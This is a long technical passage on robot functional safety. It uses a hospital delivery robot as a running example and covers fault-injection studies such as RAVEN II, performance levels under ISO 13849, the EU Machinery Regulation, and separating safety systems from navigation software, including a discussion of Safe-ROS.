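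Injecting faults at every possible location is rarely practical. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, studied chips that check a robot's planned movements for collisions. A single flipped bit can make a blocked path look clear. Testing every bit could take 24,000 hours of processor time. They instead ranked the bits by how much of the robot's path each one could hide from the check, and needed 23,000 times fewer experiments. The study covered hardware faults, but ranking locations by physical consequence makes sense for software too. The delivery robot's team should start with whatever sets speed, field length and braking.

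When a fault is injected matters as much as where, since killing the planner while the robot is charging proves nothing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated driving tests that injected faults into high-level mission commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. The faults began near checkpoints and the edges of restricted zones, where a wrong command would soon become impossible to correct.

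Testers traditionally detect a fault's effect by comparing each run with a "golden" run that had no fault. Winter and colleagues show that this fails for programs with several threads, because the threads may take turns in a different order each time, so two fault-free runs can differ. They instead had software learn conditions that held in all the fault-free runs, then looked for violations. This caught between 10% and 97% of the injected faults, depending on the program and the type of fault.

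For safety tests it is simpler to compare the robot with a stated limit. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots controlled by AI in simulation, judges each run against safety specifications. Each test also records the type of hazard, the kind of fault, its settings and the random seeds, so that others can repeat it. A small campaign for the delivery robot might include:

| Place | Inserted fault | Trigger | The test fails if |
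|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Kill the program | Driving at 1.2 m/s | Robot travels more than 1.08 m after the last command |
| Velocity topic | Drop one command | Once a second while driving | Robot brakes |
| Velocity topic | Repeat the last command indefinitely | Start of a turn | Robot is still driving on it after 0.5 s |
| Scanner-to-controller link | Cut the signal | Person-sized dummy standing ahead | Robot touches the dummy |
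| None | Relay running without a fault | Same routes | Robot behaves differently than without the relay |

The third test will fail until the developers add protection against frozen commands. For each run, testers should record whether the fault took effect, whether the robot detected it, and how far and how long the robot moved afterwards, because an entry of "passed" omits most of this information.

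### The RAVEN II experiment

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses a hazard analysis to decide which faults to inject into a physical robot, the RAVEN II, an open-source surgical robot for research. A surgeon moves the robot from a console, and control software running on ROS computes new motor commands every millisecond. A separate safety controller operates the brakes. If the software detects an excessive motor current, it stops sending a regular "watchdog" signal to the safety controller, which then triggers an emergency stop.

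The researchers used STPA to turn the possible causes of unsafe control actions into 45 scenarios. One unsafe action was a motor command given while the software and the safety controller had different values for the robot's state. Faulty USB communication could cause this mismatch, so the researchers simulated it by overwriting the state in the incoming USB data. In all, they injected faults at 25 locations in 13 software functions while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

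Most of the 2,146 injections had no visible effect, often because the injected value was within the variable's normal range. Some runs in this group did have a substantial effect, but the system crashed or went into an emergency stop before fully logging it. For scenarios in which faults did show, the researchers ran 368 injections and collected the results by hand.

Of the 45 scenarios, 23 involved corrupted console inputs or a faulty control algorithm:

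| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Unintended movement, collision or broken cables | 6 |
| Current check triggered an emergency stop | 9 |
| Robot hung with no potential harm | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

These add up to 22, and the paper doesn't account for the other one.

Some of the hazards that the safety mechanisms did not detect were violent. A constant false current command made both arms jump and broke cables on each. The researchers ran that injection only once, and each broken cable took almost an hour to repair. When they occasionally set the estimated motor speed to zero during start-up, an instrument overshot its starting position and hit the floor of the surgical field. Most of the undetected hazards were less violent. In 17 scenarios, faults in communication with the USB boards or the safety controller left the robot unable to start or unresponsive, which is still a hazard if an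 instrument is inside a patient.

Alemzadeh and colleagues traced the escapes to missing monitors. Nothing supervised the start-up movement or the USB communication, and no hardware checked the motor commands. The software checks motor current, but it can't catch a command that becomes wrong after that check. The safety controller also received no feedback from the motors and brakes, although RAVEN's original specification had required it. A propagation model based on that specification would have included this protection even though the robot lacked it.

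The researchers also found similar incidents in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about da Vinci surgical robots. In 2011 an instrument moved unexpectedly and caused a small bleed. In another case, repeated system errors about three and a half hours into pancreatic surgery forced the team to switch to open surgery. The similarities suggest the scenarios were realistic, but they can't show that the da Vinci has RAVEN's faults. The experiment is more than a decade old, so its counts describe RAVEN's software at that time.

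### Injection studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies inject a wider range of failures, mostly in simulation. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests AI agents that control a robot by calling skills such as navigation. In some of the injected faults, a skill reports success when the action is incomplete, as when the robot stops short of its target or presses a button without activating it. This kind of fault is worth including in tests of a delivery robot. If the navigation software reports "arrived" while the robot is still half inside a lift, the next program may start unloading with the doors about to close.

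Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, look at what a failure would hit. They assume that some failures are inevitable and try to choose movements that would do little harm if one happened, such as carrying hot water well to the side of a person. Their simulator, FailBench, can inject 19 types of failure, from loose joints to power loss. The published experiment covers only dropped objects, along four paths of a robot arm:

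| Path | Predicted harm | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the predictions generally agree with the simulation, which seems generous. The prediction correctly identified the best and worst paths, but it rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, and in simulation path 1 did eight times as much harm as path 3. Each path had 60 runs with a 25% chance of a drop, or about 15 drops, so a few unlucky drops could account for much of the difference. More simulation runs would easily settle whether they do.

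### When injected faults resemble real bugs

A component responds only to what it receives, so, as Procter and Feiler point out, it makes no difference to the receiver whether bad input comes from a fault in the sender or from something further back. If the planner stops sending messages, the effect on the driver is the same whether a tester killed the planner or a bug crashed it. An injected omission is therefore a realistic test of the driver, even though it is nothing like the programming mistake behind a real crash.

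An injected fault resembles a real bug less closely when the bug affects several components at once. A memory leak slows the planner, the localisation node and perhaps the driver's timer before anything crashes, whereas killing the planner in a test leaves the other components with plenty of memory. Real bugs can also depend on timing. The fault in the cancelled delivery appeared only when a cancellation arrived during route planning, and people tend to cancel when they are near the robot and want it to stop. Injecting faults at random times would therefore underestimate the danger.

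Missing requirements are the hardest faults to imitate by fault injection because there is no line of code to corrupt. A tester could move a dummy towards the delivery robot at walking speed, but only if someone had already realised that the robot must handle people walking towards it.

Winter and colleagues note that fault injection lacks an established "coupling hypothesis". In mutation testing, where testers make small changes to code and check whether the tests detect them, the hypothesis is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Without an established equivalent for fault injection, surviving a thousand injected faults is weak evidence about undiscovered bugs.

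One remedy is to reintroduce real bugs, which ROBUST's software images make practical for some ROS components. *RoboDx* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can diagnose robot faults, describes an earlier benchmark with 33 real defects from a ROS 2 navigation system. RoboDx itself injects known faults into generated navigation software. Real defects are more convincing but scarce, whereas a team can inject as many faults as it needs and knows the cause of each. The team can use old bugs to check that its injected faults produce similar behaviour, then use injection to cover combinations missing from the bug record.

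### Signs of a misleading campaign

A high percentage of harmless outcomes is easy to misread. Suppose testers crash the delivery robot's planner 1,000 times at random moments, and the robot is standing still in 900 of them. All 900 are harmless, as are 60 of the 100 planner crashes that happen while the robot is driving. The testers could truthfully report that 96% of the crashes were harmless, although the robot failed the test in 40% of those that happened while it was driving. A reviewer should ask for the results by trigger and should never use the overall percentage to estimate the probability of harm in use.

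Reviewers should also look for runs with no data because, as RAVEN shows, the worst runs may be the ones that stop the recorder. If the campaign's report has no category for incomplete logs, somebody has either discarded those runs or counted them as harmless.

The injection tool can cause failures of its own. Alemzadeh and colleagues first injected faults with a debugger that briefly paused the program. RAVEN's control loop has only a millisecond for each cycle, and the pauses alone made the instruments vibrate and move, so they switched to compiling faults into the loop's code. Without a run in which the tool was active but injected nothing, they might have blamed the movements on the faults.

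Sometimes the test set-up is at fault. *RoboFACTS* (2026) describes 80 attempts at automated robot trials, most of them with deliberate faults in the set-up, such as a simulator left running from an earlier trial or a data folder that the recorder couldn't write to. An automatic check before each trial blocked three of the faults in all 15 attempts. It also checked for a complete set of programs left over from another trial, but missed them. Leftover programs are a particular danger in ROS because an old planner can keep publishing on the same topic as the new one. A tester who kills only the new planner would then see the robot drive on normally, and might record that it had tolerated the crash.

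## Setting the required integrity from laws and standards

Even if months of fault injection turn up no way to defeat the delivery robot's protective stop, the manufacturer still has to show that the stop is dependable enough. It can't set that threshold alone. In Europe, the law sets the goals and technical standards supply most of the numerical requirements. A manufacturer may depart from a standard, but it must then show by other means that the robot meets the law, which is usually more work.

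### Which standard applies to which robot

ISO 12100 applies to all machines and describes how to assess their risks. The manufacturer defines what the machine is for and how people might misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, and reduces those that are too high. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer first tries to design the hazard out, then adds protective devices, and uses warnings for whatever risk remains. The delivery robot's team should therefore consider a lower speed before a longer scanner field, and both before a warning sign.

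ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions. Both draw on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electronic systems. Standards for particular products take precedence over the general ones where they differ:

| Robot | Standard | Edition or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm and the cell around it | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 |
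| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | 2023 |
| Service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014; final draft of a second edition in June 2026 |
| Other industrial mobile robot | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Balancing or legged industrial robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The delivery robot is a service robot. Part 2 of the industrial standard excludes service robots in places open to the public, and hazards caused by a robot moving around (ISO, 2025). ISO 3691-4 looks like a better fit because a hospital transport robot is much like a small driverless truck, though it refers to ISO 13482 for trucks in public areas. If the robot also uses a basement closed to visitors, the team could check it against both ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13482.

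The new edition of ISO 13482 will cover personal and commercial service robots, with requirements for physical contact between people and robots and more information on functional safety. It excludes medical applications. A robot that only carries medicines does not treat patients, but its manufacturer should get confirmation early that it is not a medical device, because medical devices come under different laws.

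Robots that have to balance have been harder to fit under existing standards. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. IEEE (2025) likewise found that most robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Cutting the power is a good way to bring most machines to a safe state, but a humanoid without power may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

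ISO's committee draft covers such robots, including two-legged and four-legged ones, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other settings it refers to standards such as ISO 13482, so the new standard would not cover a humanoid delivering medicines in the same corridor.

The United States has its own series of safety standards for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the last part, published in September 2026, covers the duties of companies that use these robots.

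### What changed in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to the delivery robot, but its 2025 revision is still useful for analysing robot software. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool on the end of the arm. The split makes sense because an arm that is harmless on its own may be dangerous once somebody fits a blade to it.

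The most important change for software is in the safety functions. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, and the new edition requires more than 20. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) describes the aim as making functional safety requirements "more explicit rather than implied". An engineer can work out what happens if the output of each named function is missing, late or wrong, but can much more easily overlook a function that the standard only implies.

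The revision also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, the same requirements previously applied to every industrial robot, even one too weak to do much harm. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. More powerful robots are in Class II and must meet stricter requirements. For example, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* notes that a Class II robot's speed must be safely monitored in manual reduced-speed mode, which technicians use to teach the robot its movements. The delivery robot weighs 80 kg and drives at 1,200 mm/s, so it would be far outside Class I.

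The class can't replace a risk assessment of the whole application, because even a weak arm can hold a scalpel. According to The Robot Report, Part 2 emphasizes this assessment.

People and robots increasingly share workspaces without a fence. The rules for this used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, but the 2025 revision moved them into the main standard. A hospital should be careful about borrowing the old document's limits on contact force and pressure, because they came from tests on healthy adults, and a push that a factory worker barely notices could knock over a frail patient.

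The last major addition is cybersecurity. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes it as covered to the extent that it affects the safety of industrial robots. In the failure analysis, an intruder who raises a speed limit and a programmer who mistypes it cause the same failure mode, a wrong value. The two cases may need different protection, because an intruder can also disable the check that would catch the typing mistake.

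### The protective stop's required performance level

ISO 13849 grades safety functions from a, the lowest performance level, to e. To find the level that a function needs, engineers imagine the machine without it. They then judge how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way:

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
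|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally reversible | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight, normally reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious, normally irreversible, or death | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious, normally irreversible, or death | Frequent or long | d | e |

The delivery robot can cause serious injury. At 80 kg and 1.2 m/s, it can knock over an elderly patient, who may never fully recover from a broken hip. Exposure is frequent because the robot meets people in the corridor every few minutes. The required level is therefore d or e, depending on whether people can avoid being hit.

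Most people have time to step aside, because the robot comes towards them at walking pace and in plain view. This gives level d. But a patient with a walking frame may be unable to move quickly enough, so the level for that patient is e.

The manufacturer chooses level d and records the assumption that anyone who can't step aside has someone with them who can help. ISO 3691-4 supports this choice, since it also requires level d for detecting people near driverless trucks, but those trucks mostly work around trained staff. The assumption is the weakest part of the assessment, and it is false for the patient waiting alone by the lift. If the hospital can't make sure that such patients have company, the required level rises to e.

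Safety laser scanners generally reach only level d, so for level e the robot would need a second means of detection that doesn't fail in the same way. Driving more slowly would give more people time to step aside, which might justify level d. The injury could still be serious, though, because even a gentle push can make a frail person fall.

ISO 13849 also lets engineers lower the required level by one if they can justify that the hazardous event is improbable. The manufacturer should not take this reduction. The navigation software already steers around people, so the robot may seldom need its protective stop, but nobody knows how often that software fails, and it relies on the same scanner as the stop.

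The stop also depends on other functions. At 1.5 m/s the robot would need this much room:

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m

The field reaches only 1.0 m, so a robot moving slightly too fast will not stop in time even if its scanner, controller and brakes all work. The functions that limit its speed to 1.2 m/s and set the field's length therefore also need level d.

### From a level to a failure rate

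Each performance level has a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and the two scales correspond roughly as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
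| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The delivery robot's stop must therefore have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers add up the rates of all the parts that the function needs. With invented but plausible figures:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Safety scanner | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
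| Brake circuit | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole function | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is within the range for performance level d. If 100 robots each drive for 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would have one such failure about every 17 years on average. Injuries from these failures would be less frequent, because a failed stop hurts someone only if the robot then drives at them.

Under ISO 13849, a circuit's performance level depends on its dangerous failure rate and also on whether it has a second channel, what share of dangerous faults its self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels. An assessor who receives only the summed failure rate should ask for the other three.

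### Why the rate leaves out software

The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁷ covers only random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, and no parts catalogue lists a rate for them, so the calculation in effect treats the software as perfect.

The calculated failure rate can be far too low. Suppose a new release of the safety controller's software ignores people who enter the field while the robot is switching between two field lengths. All 100 robots have the same fault, and the conditions that trigger it arise once a week somewhere in the fleet. That is 52 dangerous failures in 200,000 hours, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is almost 900 times the calculated rate and too high even for level a, even though the hardware calculation has not changed.

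The standards therefore judge software by how people developed it. For safety software, ISO 13849 requires a written specification, a modular design, reviews, tests against the specification and control of later changes, with additional measures at the higher levels. IEC 62061 is similar. Its consolidated edition of March 2026 includes requirements on the independence of software verification, so developers can't simply approve their own work (IEC, 2026). IEC 61508 lists techniques in tables and recommends them more strongly as the SIL rises. Testing a program long enough to measure its failure rate would be more direct, but at these levels it would usually take far too many hours.

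A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but there is little evidence that software developed for level d fails less than once in a million hours. The level mostly reflects what committees of experts consider a reasonable amount of care. The process also can't correct a bad requirement, such as the delivery robot's 1.0 m field, unless somebody notices the error.

Voting on the final text of a new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. According to IEC's (2026) summary, the new Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved. Systematic capability is a measure of how confident we can be, given how the component was developed, that design faults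 won't make the safety function fail.

The new edition also covers artificial intelligence. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, applies IEC 61508 directly to one class of AI software and requires another class to also meet a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can keep selling products that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the directive before that date.

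The Regulation sets legal requirements but no performance levels. Faults in a control system's hardware or logic and foreseeable human mistakes during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Some of the provisions apply directly to the delivery robot's known problems. Operators must not be able to change settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation, as shortening the scanner field to 0.6 m would. The robot must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and record changes to its software or configuration. The log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator find out which version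 a robot was running on the day of an accident.

A hospital can also acquire legal duties. Under European Union rules, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. If the hospital bolts a tall cabinet onto the robot and then has to add ballast to stop it tipping over, the hospital may well legally become the manufacturer.

### When an outside body must assess

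Delivery robots are not on the Regulation's list of product categories with special assessment rules, so the manufacturer can do its own assessment and declare that the robot complies. The CE marking on most machines does not mean that somebody independent has examined them, though many buyers assume it does.

Part B of the list includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Among the robot's bought-in parts, this covers the safety scanner and probably the safety controller. Their makers may assess these parts themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting, show that the Commission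 was still preparing its first list of harmonised standards under the Regulation. Scanner makers should check whether their standard has been added to that list before they plan to assess their own products.

Products in Part A always need a notified body. This part includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a system built in, though the notified body then assesses only that system. The delivery robot would fall under Part A if it used a learning camera system to decide when to stop for people, but not if it only learned to choose faster routes, because choosing a route is not a safety function.

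A camera system that learned to recognise people during development and doesn't change after sale is difficult to classify. On an ordinary reading, a model with fixed parameters is not evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, focuses on capability instead, arguing that a system that learned before sale can still count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that learning. The wording of the Regulation doesn't settle the matter, and certification companies would gain business from a broad reading. A manufacturer with a fixed model should still ask a notified body early whether it needs an assessment, since finding out just before launch could delay the launch by months.

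The rules for AI in machines changed again in July 2026. Machines with AI safety functions were going to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are ready, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

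Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI is replacing mechanical safeguards, and workers can die if it fails. The timetable is less concerning than this suggests, since the European Union also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028. But the critics will be right if the new requirements the Commission writes are weaker than the AI Act's.

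### Where the rules ask for failure modes

A team that has spent months listing failure modes may be surprised by how few standards ask for the list. Most of them ask about failures in hardware and about process in software:

| Rule | Failures to consider | Demands on software |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Hazards, including those from malfunctions | No development process |
| ISO 10218 | Loss of named safety functions | Process, mainly through ISO 13849 or IEC 62061 |
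| ISO 13849 | Lists of typical hardware faults | Process that depends on the performance level |
| IEC 62061 | Dangerous hardware failures | Process with independent verification |
| IEC 61508, new edition | Hardware failures and a software failure analysis | Process that depends on the SIL |
| UL 4600 | Hazards and fault models | Evidence for the claims in the safety case |
| Machinery Regulation | Any fault or error that could lead to a hazardous situation | Protection, identification and logging of safety software |

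IEC 61508 is the most interesting of these for anyone with a failure taxonomy, because its new Part 3 moves software failure analysis from the functional safety assessment to the design of the software architecture (IEC, 2026). This is an improvement. If engineers find during design that a late position message makes the planner use old data, they can still change how the planner reads those messages. By the time of the assessment, they may only be able to document why the problem is acceptable.

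UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case but no particular development method or performance level. The developer has to identify the hazards and the ways the product can go wrong, then argue that the risk is acceptable. This leaves room for new technology, but the result also depends heavily on how thorough the reviewer is. For the delivery robot, UL 4600 would be a useful checklist, but the stop function would still need the performance level that ISO 13849 requires.

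The Machinery Regulation doesn't use the language of failure modes, but several of its requirements for control systems translate easily:

| Legal requirement | Failure mode it rules out | Example on the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| No unexpected start | Commission or early | Brakes release before the person has left the field |
| Nothing may prevent stopping after a stop command | Omission | Robot drives on after a nurse cancels the delivery |
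| No uncontrolled change of parameters that could be hazardous | Wrong value | Scanner field changes from 1.0 m to 0.6 m at full speed |
| Protective devices stay fully effective or command a stop | Omission | Scanner goes silent and the robot keeps driving |

These requirements don't set a deadline for the protective stop. A braking command that comes 0.3 s too late would still violate the general rule against hazardous errors, but only the manufacturer's own calculation shows that it is too late.

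The list of hazardous failure modes is therefore worth keeping even where no standard requires it. For each entry, the team can ask which function prevents the injury and what performance level that function needs. This sometimes reveals a safety function that nobody had recognised as one. The timeout in the delivery robot's driver started as a convenience for developers, but after a planner crash only the timeout stops the robot from hitting a patient beside it. The injury, exposure and chance of avoidance are the same as for the protective stop, so the timeout also needs level d. It runs on the same ordinary Linux computer as the navigation software, so the manufacturer would have to show that no other program on that computer can delay or disable it.

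## Separating the safety functions from the autonomy software

It would be hard to prove that no other program on the planner's computer will ever delay the driver's timeout, because autonomy software is so large and developers keep adding to it. The drone autopilot ArduPilot alone has about 678,000 lines of code (Katz, Timperley and Le Goues, 2022, *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*).

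Developers usually leave the navigation software uncertified and add a small, separately developed safety system that can always stop or slow the robot. The safety system only enforces limits and does not choose the route. MiR, which makes industrial mobile robots, describes such a system in its MiR250 guide and says each safety function follows ISO 13849-1.

### The parts of a safety system

The delivery robot's safety system starts with its safety-rated laser scanner, which, unlike an ordinary one, tests itself continually and signals a stop if a test fails. The signal goes to the safety controller, which has two channels that check each other. Springs apply the brakes unless electricity holds them off, so a cut cable or a flat battery also stops the robot.

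The controller also enforces the speed limit. At speeds up to about 1.46 m/s, the 1.0 m field gives the robot enough room to stop before it reaches a person standing still. The controller can therefore trip at 1.3 m/s, which is below that limit and leaves room for small fluctuations around the normal 1.2 m/s. Some robots slow down before they have to stop. *An indoor DSO-based ceiling-vision odometry system* (2024) describes a robot built to carry two tonnes, whose scanner has a zone that slows it near obstacles.

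A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop when an expected signal fails to arrive. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested one on a humanoid that receives its stop commands over a wireless link. They interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the access point, and repeated each test three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell over in one stop out of five would still complete all 12 trials without falling about 7% of the time.

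A runtime monitor watches the robot in operation and intervenes when it breaks a stated limit. The speed check is a simple example. Others do more than stop the robot:

- The guide-dog robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) has a filter that reduces only the part of a velocity command that would bring it too close to an obstacle. The filter works the same way whether the command comes from a conventional planner or a learned one, and it could equally check commands from a language model.
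- In a Simplex architecture, a monitor transfers control from a complex controller to a simpler one when the robot nears the edge of safe operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a rover in a corridor whose monitor divides the surroundings into three safety zones.
- Katz and colleagues trained a monitor on low-level signals such as the number of instructions executed. It can detect an error before it causes a failure, for example when one drone command corrupts memory that only a later command will read.

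A learned model of "normal" execution is useful for finding bugs, but it would be a poor basis for the protective stop. It is much harder for an engineer to say which errors the model will miss than to calculate whether 1.3 m/s is too fast.

### When the two systems are independent

The safety system must be able to stop the robot without help from the navigation software, and the navigation software must not be able to change the safety system's limits. A single cause must not make both systems fail. Running the safety program on separate hardware is not enough to meet these requirements.

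A safety function's dependence on a network is easy to overlook. Zhang, Jocelyn and colleagues (2024) assessed mobile robots during their configuration and found that reliable Wi-Fi was important for detecting obstacles in time. A safety function can use a wireless link if losing the link stops the robot, as in the humanoid's case, but it shouldn't need the link to detect a person.

The delivery robot's navigation software may read the scanner's measurements as long as it can't write anything back. Sharing the scanner saves the cost of a second one, but the robot's fault tree showed that navigation then can't serve as a second layer of protection against scanner failures.

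Engineers call a shared cause of failure a common cause. ISO 13849 requires a two-channel design to score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against common causes, such as physically separating the channels. For a cross-check under IEC 62061, Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels. If each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, this assumption means that both fail together about once in ten million hours. That is 100,000 times more often than if the failures were independent, in which case the chance of both failing in the same hour would be one in a trillion.

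Both figures apply to hardware, since two channels running the same program share all its faults. Using a different program in each channel helps, but it won't correct a mistake in the specification that both teams worked from.

### Safe-ROS

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, build a separate safety system for a ROS robot and prove some of its properties. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. One subsystem navigates with standard ROS packages. The other enforces a single requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. It works in three steps:

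1. A Java program reads the laser distances. If the shortest is under 5 cm, it gives a software agent the belief "too close".
2. The agent has only one plan, which is to request a stop when it has that belief.
3. A relay node between navigation and the wheels receives the request and replaces velocity commands with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. They checked it with AJPF, a model checker that goes through all the agent's possible executions, and confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

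The words "eventually" and "believes" limit what this proves. AJPF can't express the deadline, so an agent that took a minute to stop would also pass. The proof also starts from the agent's beliefs, so it would still hold if the laser missed the obstacle or the stop request never reached the wheels.

The researchers modeled the relay in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover. They proved that after a stop request the relay changes every velocity command to zero, and that otherwise it passes commands on unchanged. However, a stop request in the model only sets a flag, and the relay sends the zero command when the next velocity command arrives. If the planner has crashed, no next command arrives, and a driver that repeats the last command it received, like the delivery robot's, would keep the wheels turning.

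The model also handles restarting differently from the paper's description. Its relay blocks movement until it receives an explicit "false", but the paper says that driving resumes once stop requests cease. Both problems look easy to fix. They show why a reviewer should compare a proof with the program that actually runs, which here is written in Python, not Dafny.

The researchers tested the robot on a simulated mission with three inspection points. The safety system had to step in repeatedly, even after they adjusted the planner to avoid unsafe areas. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels while it drove, and the robot stopped every time. The 5 cm limit would not suit the delivery robot, which can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below about 0.19 m/s.

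Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their two subsystems share a laser and a computer, although the design would allow separate ones. They say a full safety argument would also have to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance, because the robot might stop next to something hazardous. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the two subsystems together make the whole robot safe, and that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. A verified agent would be more useful for harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

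### What the delivery robot's scanner makes harmless

Suppose somebody is standing still in front of the delivery robot. The planner may fail to account for them, follow an old path, or crash while the driver repeats its last command. The localisation node may place the robot in the wrong corridor. None of these failures will make the robot hit that person, because the scanner and brakes don't depend on this software. The main advantage of a separate safety system is that an engineer can make this claim without finding every bug in the planner.

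The claim doesn't extend to people who walk towards the robot faster than 0.28 m/s, unless the manufacturer lengthens the field or lowers the speed. MiR's *Residual risks* likewise warns that the MiR250 can strike people who walk towards it or its intended path. Even for people standing still, some failures and situations get past the scanner:

| Failure or situation | Result | Possible protection |
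|---|---|---|
| Speed reads 1.0 m/s when it is 1.2 m/s | Controller may select the 0.6 m field; robot hits the person at 0.6 m/s | Second speed measurement that doesn't use the wheels |
| Load sticks out 0.3 m at chest height | Load touches the person just before the robot stops, at about 0.24 m/s | Frame that prevents overhanging loads |
| Controller's clock runs at a third of its proper speed | Reaction takes 0.6 s; robot needs 1.20 m to stop | Watchdog with its own clock |
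| Robot turns on the spot beside a patient | A rear corner hits the patient | Side scanners or a low turning speed |

The wrong speed is the least obvious case. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s covers 0.24 m before it starts braking, which leaves 0.36 m of the short field. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it is still moving at √(1.2² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.36) = 0.6 m/s at contact.

A robot may measure its speed wrongly because an encoder, the sensor that measures how fast a wheel turns, is slipping. SICK's *safety notes encoder motor feedback systems and inclination sensors* requires designers either to rule out a failure of the coupling to the drive shaft or to take additional measures. Comparing the encoders on both wheels would reveal a slipping coupling. But if a technician fits wheels that are 20% larger, the speeds calculated from both encoders will be too low by the same proportion, so comparing them won't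 reveal the error.

Changing the protective field at the wrong moment can cause problems even when the speeds are correct. SICK, a scanner manufacturer, warns that somebody may already be in the new field when the scanner switches to it. When the delivery robot leaves a doorway, the 1.0 m field must therefore become active before the robot accelerates.

Losing shared power is less dangerous than a voltage surge. The brakes engage when the power fails, but a surge could damage both channels of the safety controller at once. A shared clock is also dangerous because its failure can go undetected. If the watchdog uses the same slow clock as the controller, it will measure the usual 0.2 s when 0.6 s have actually passed.

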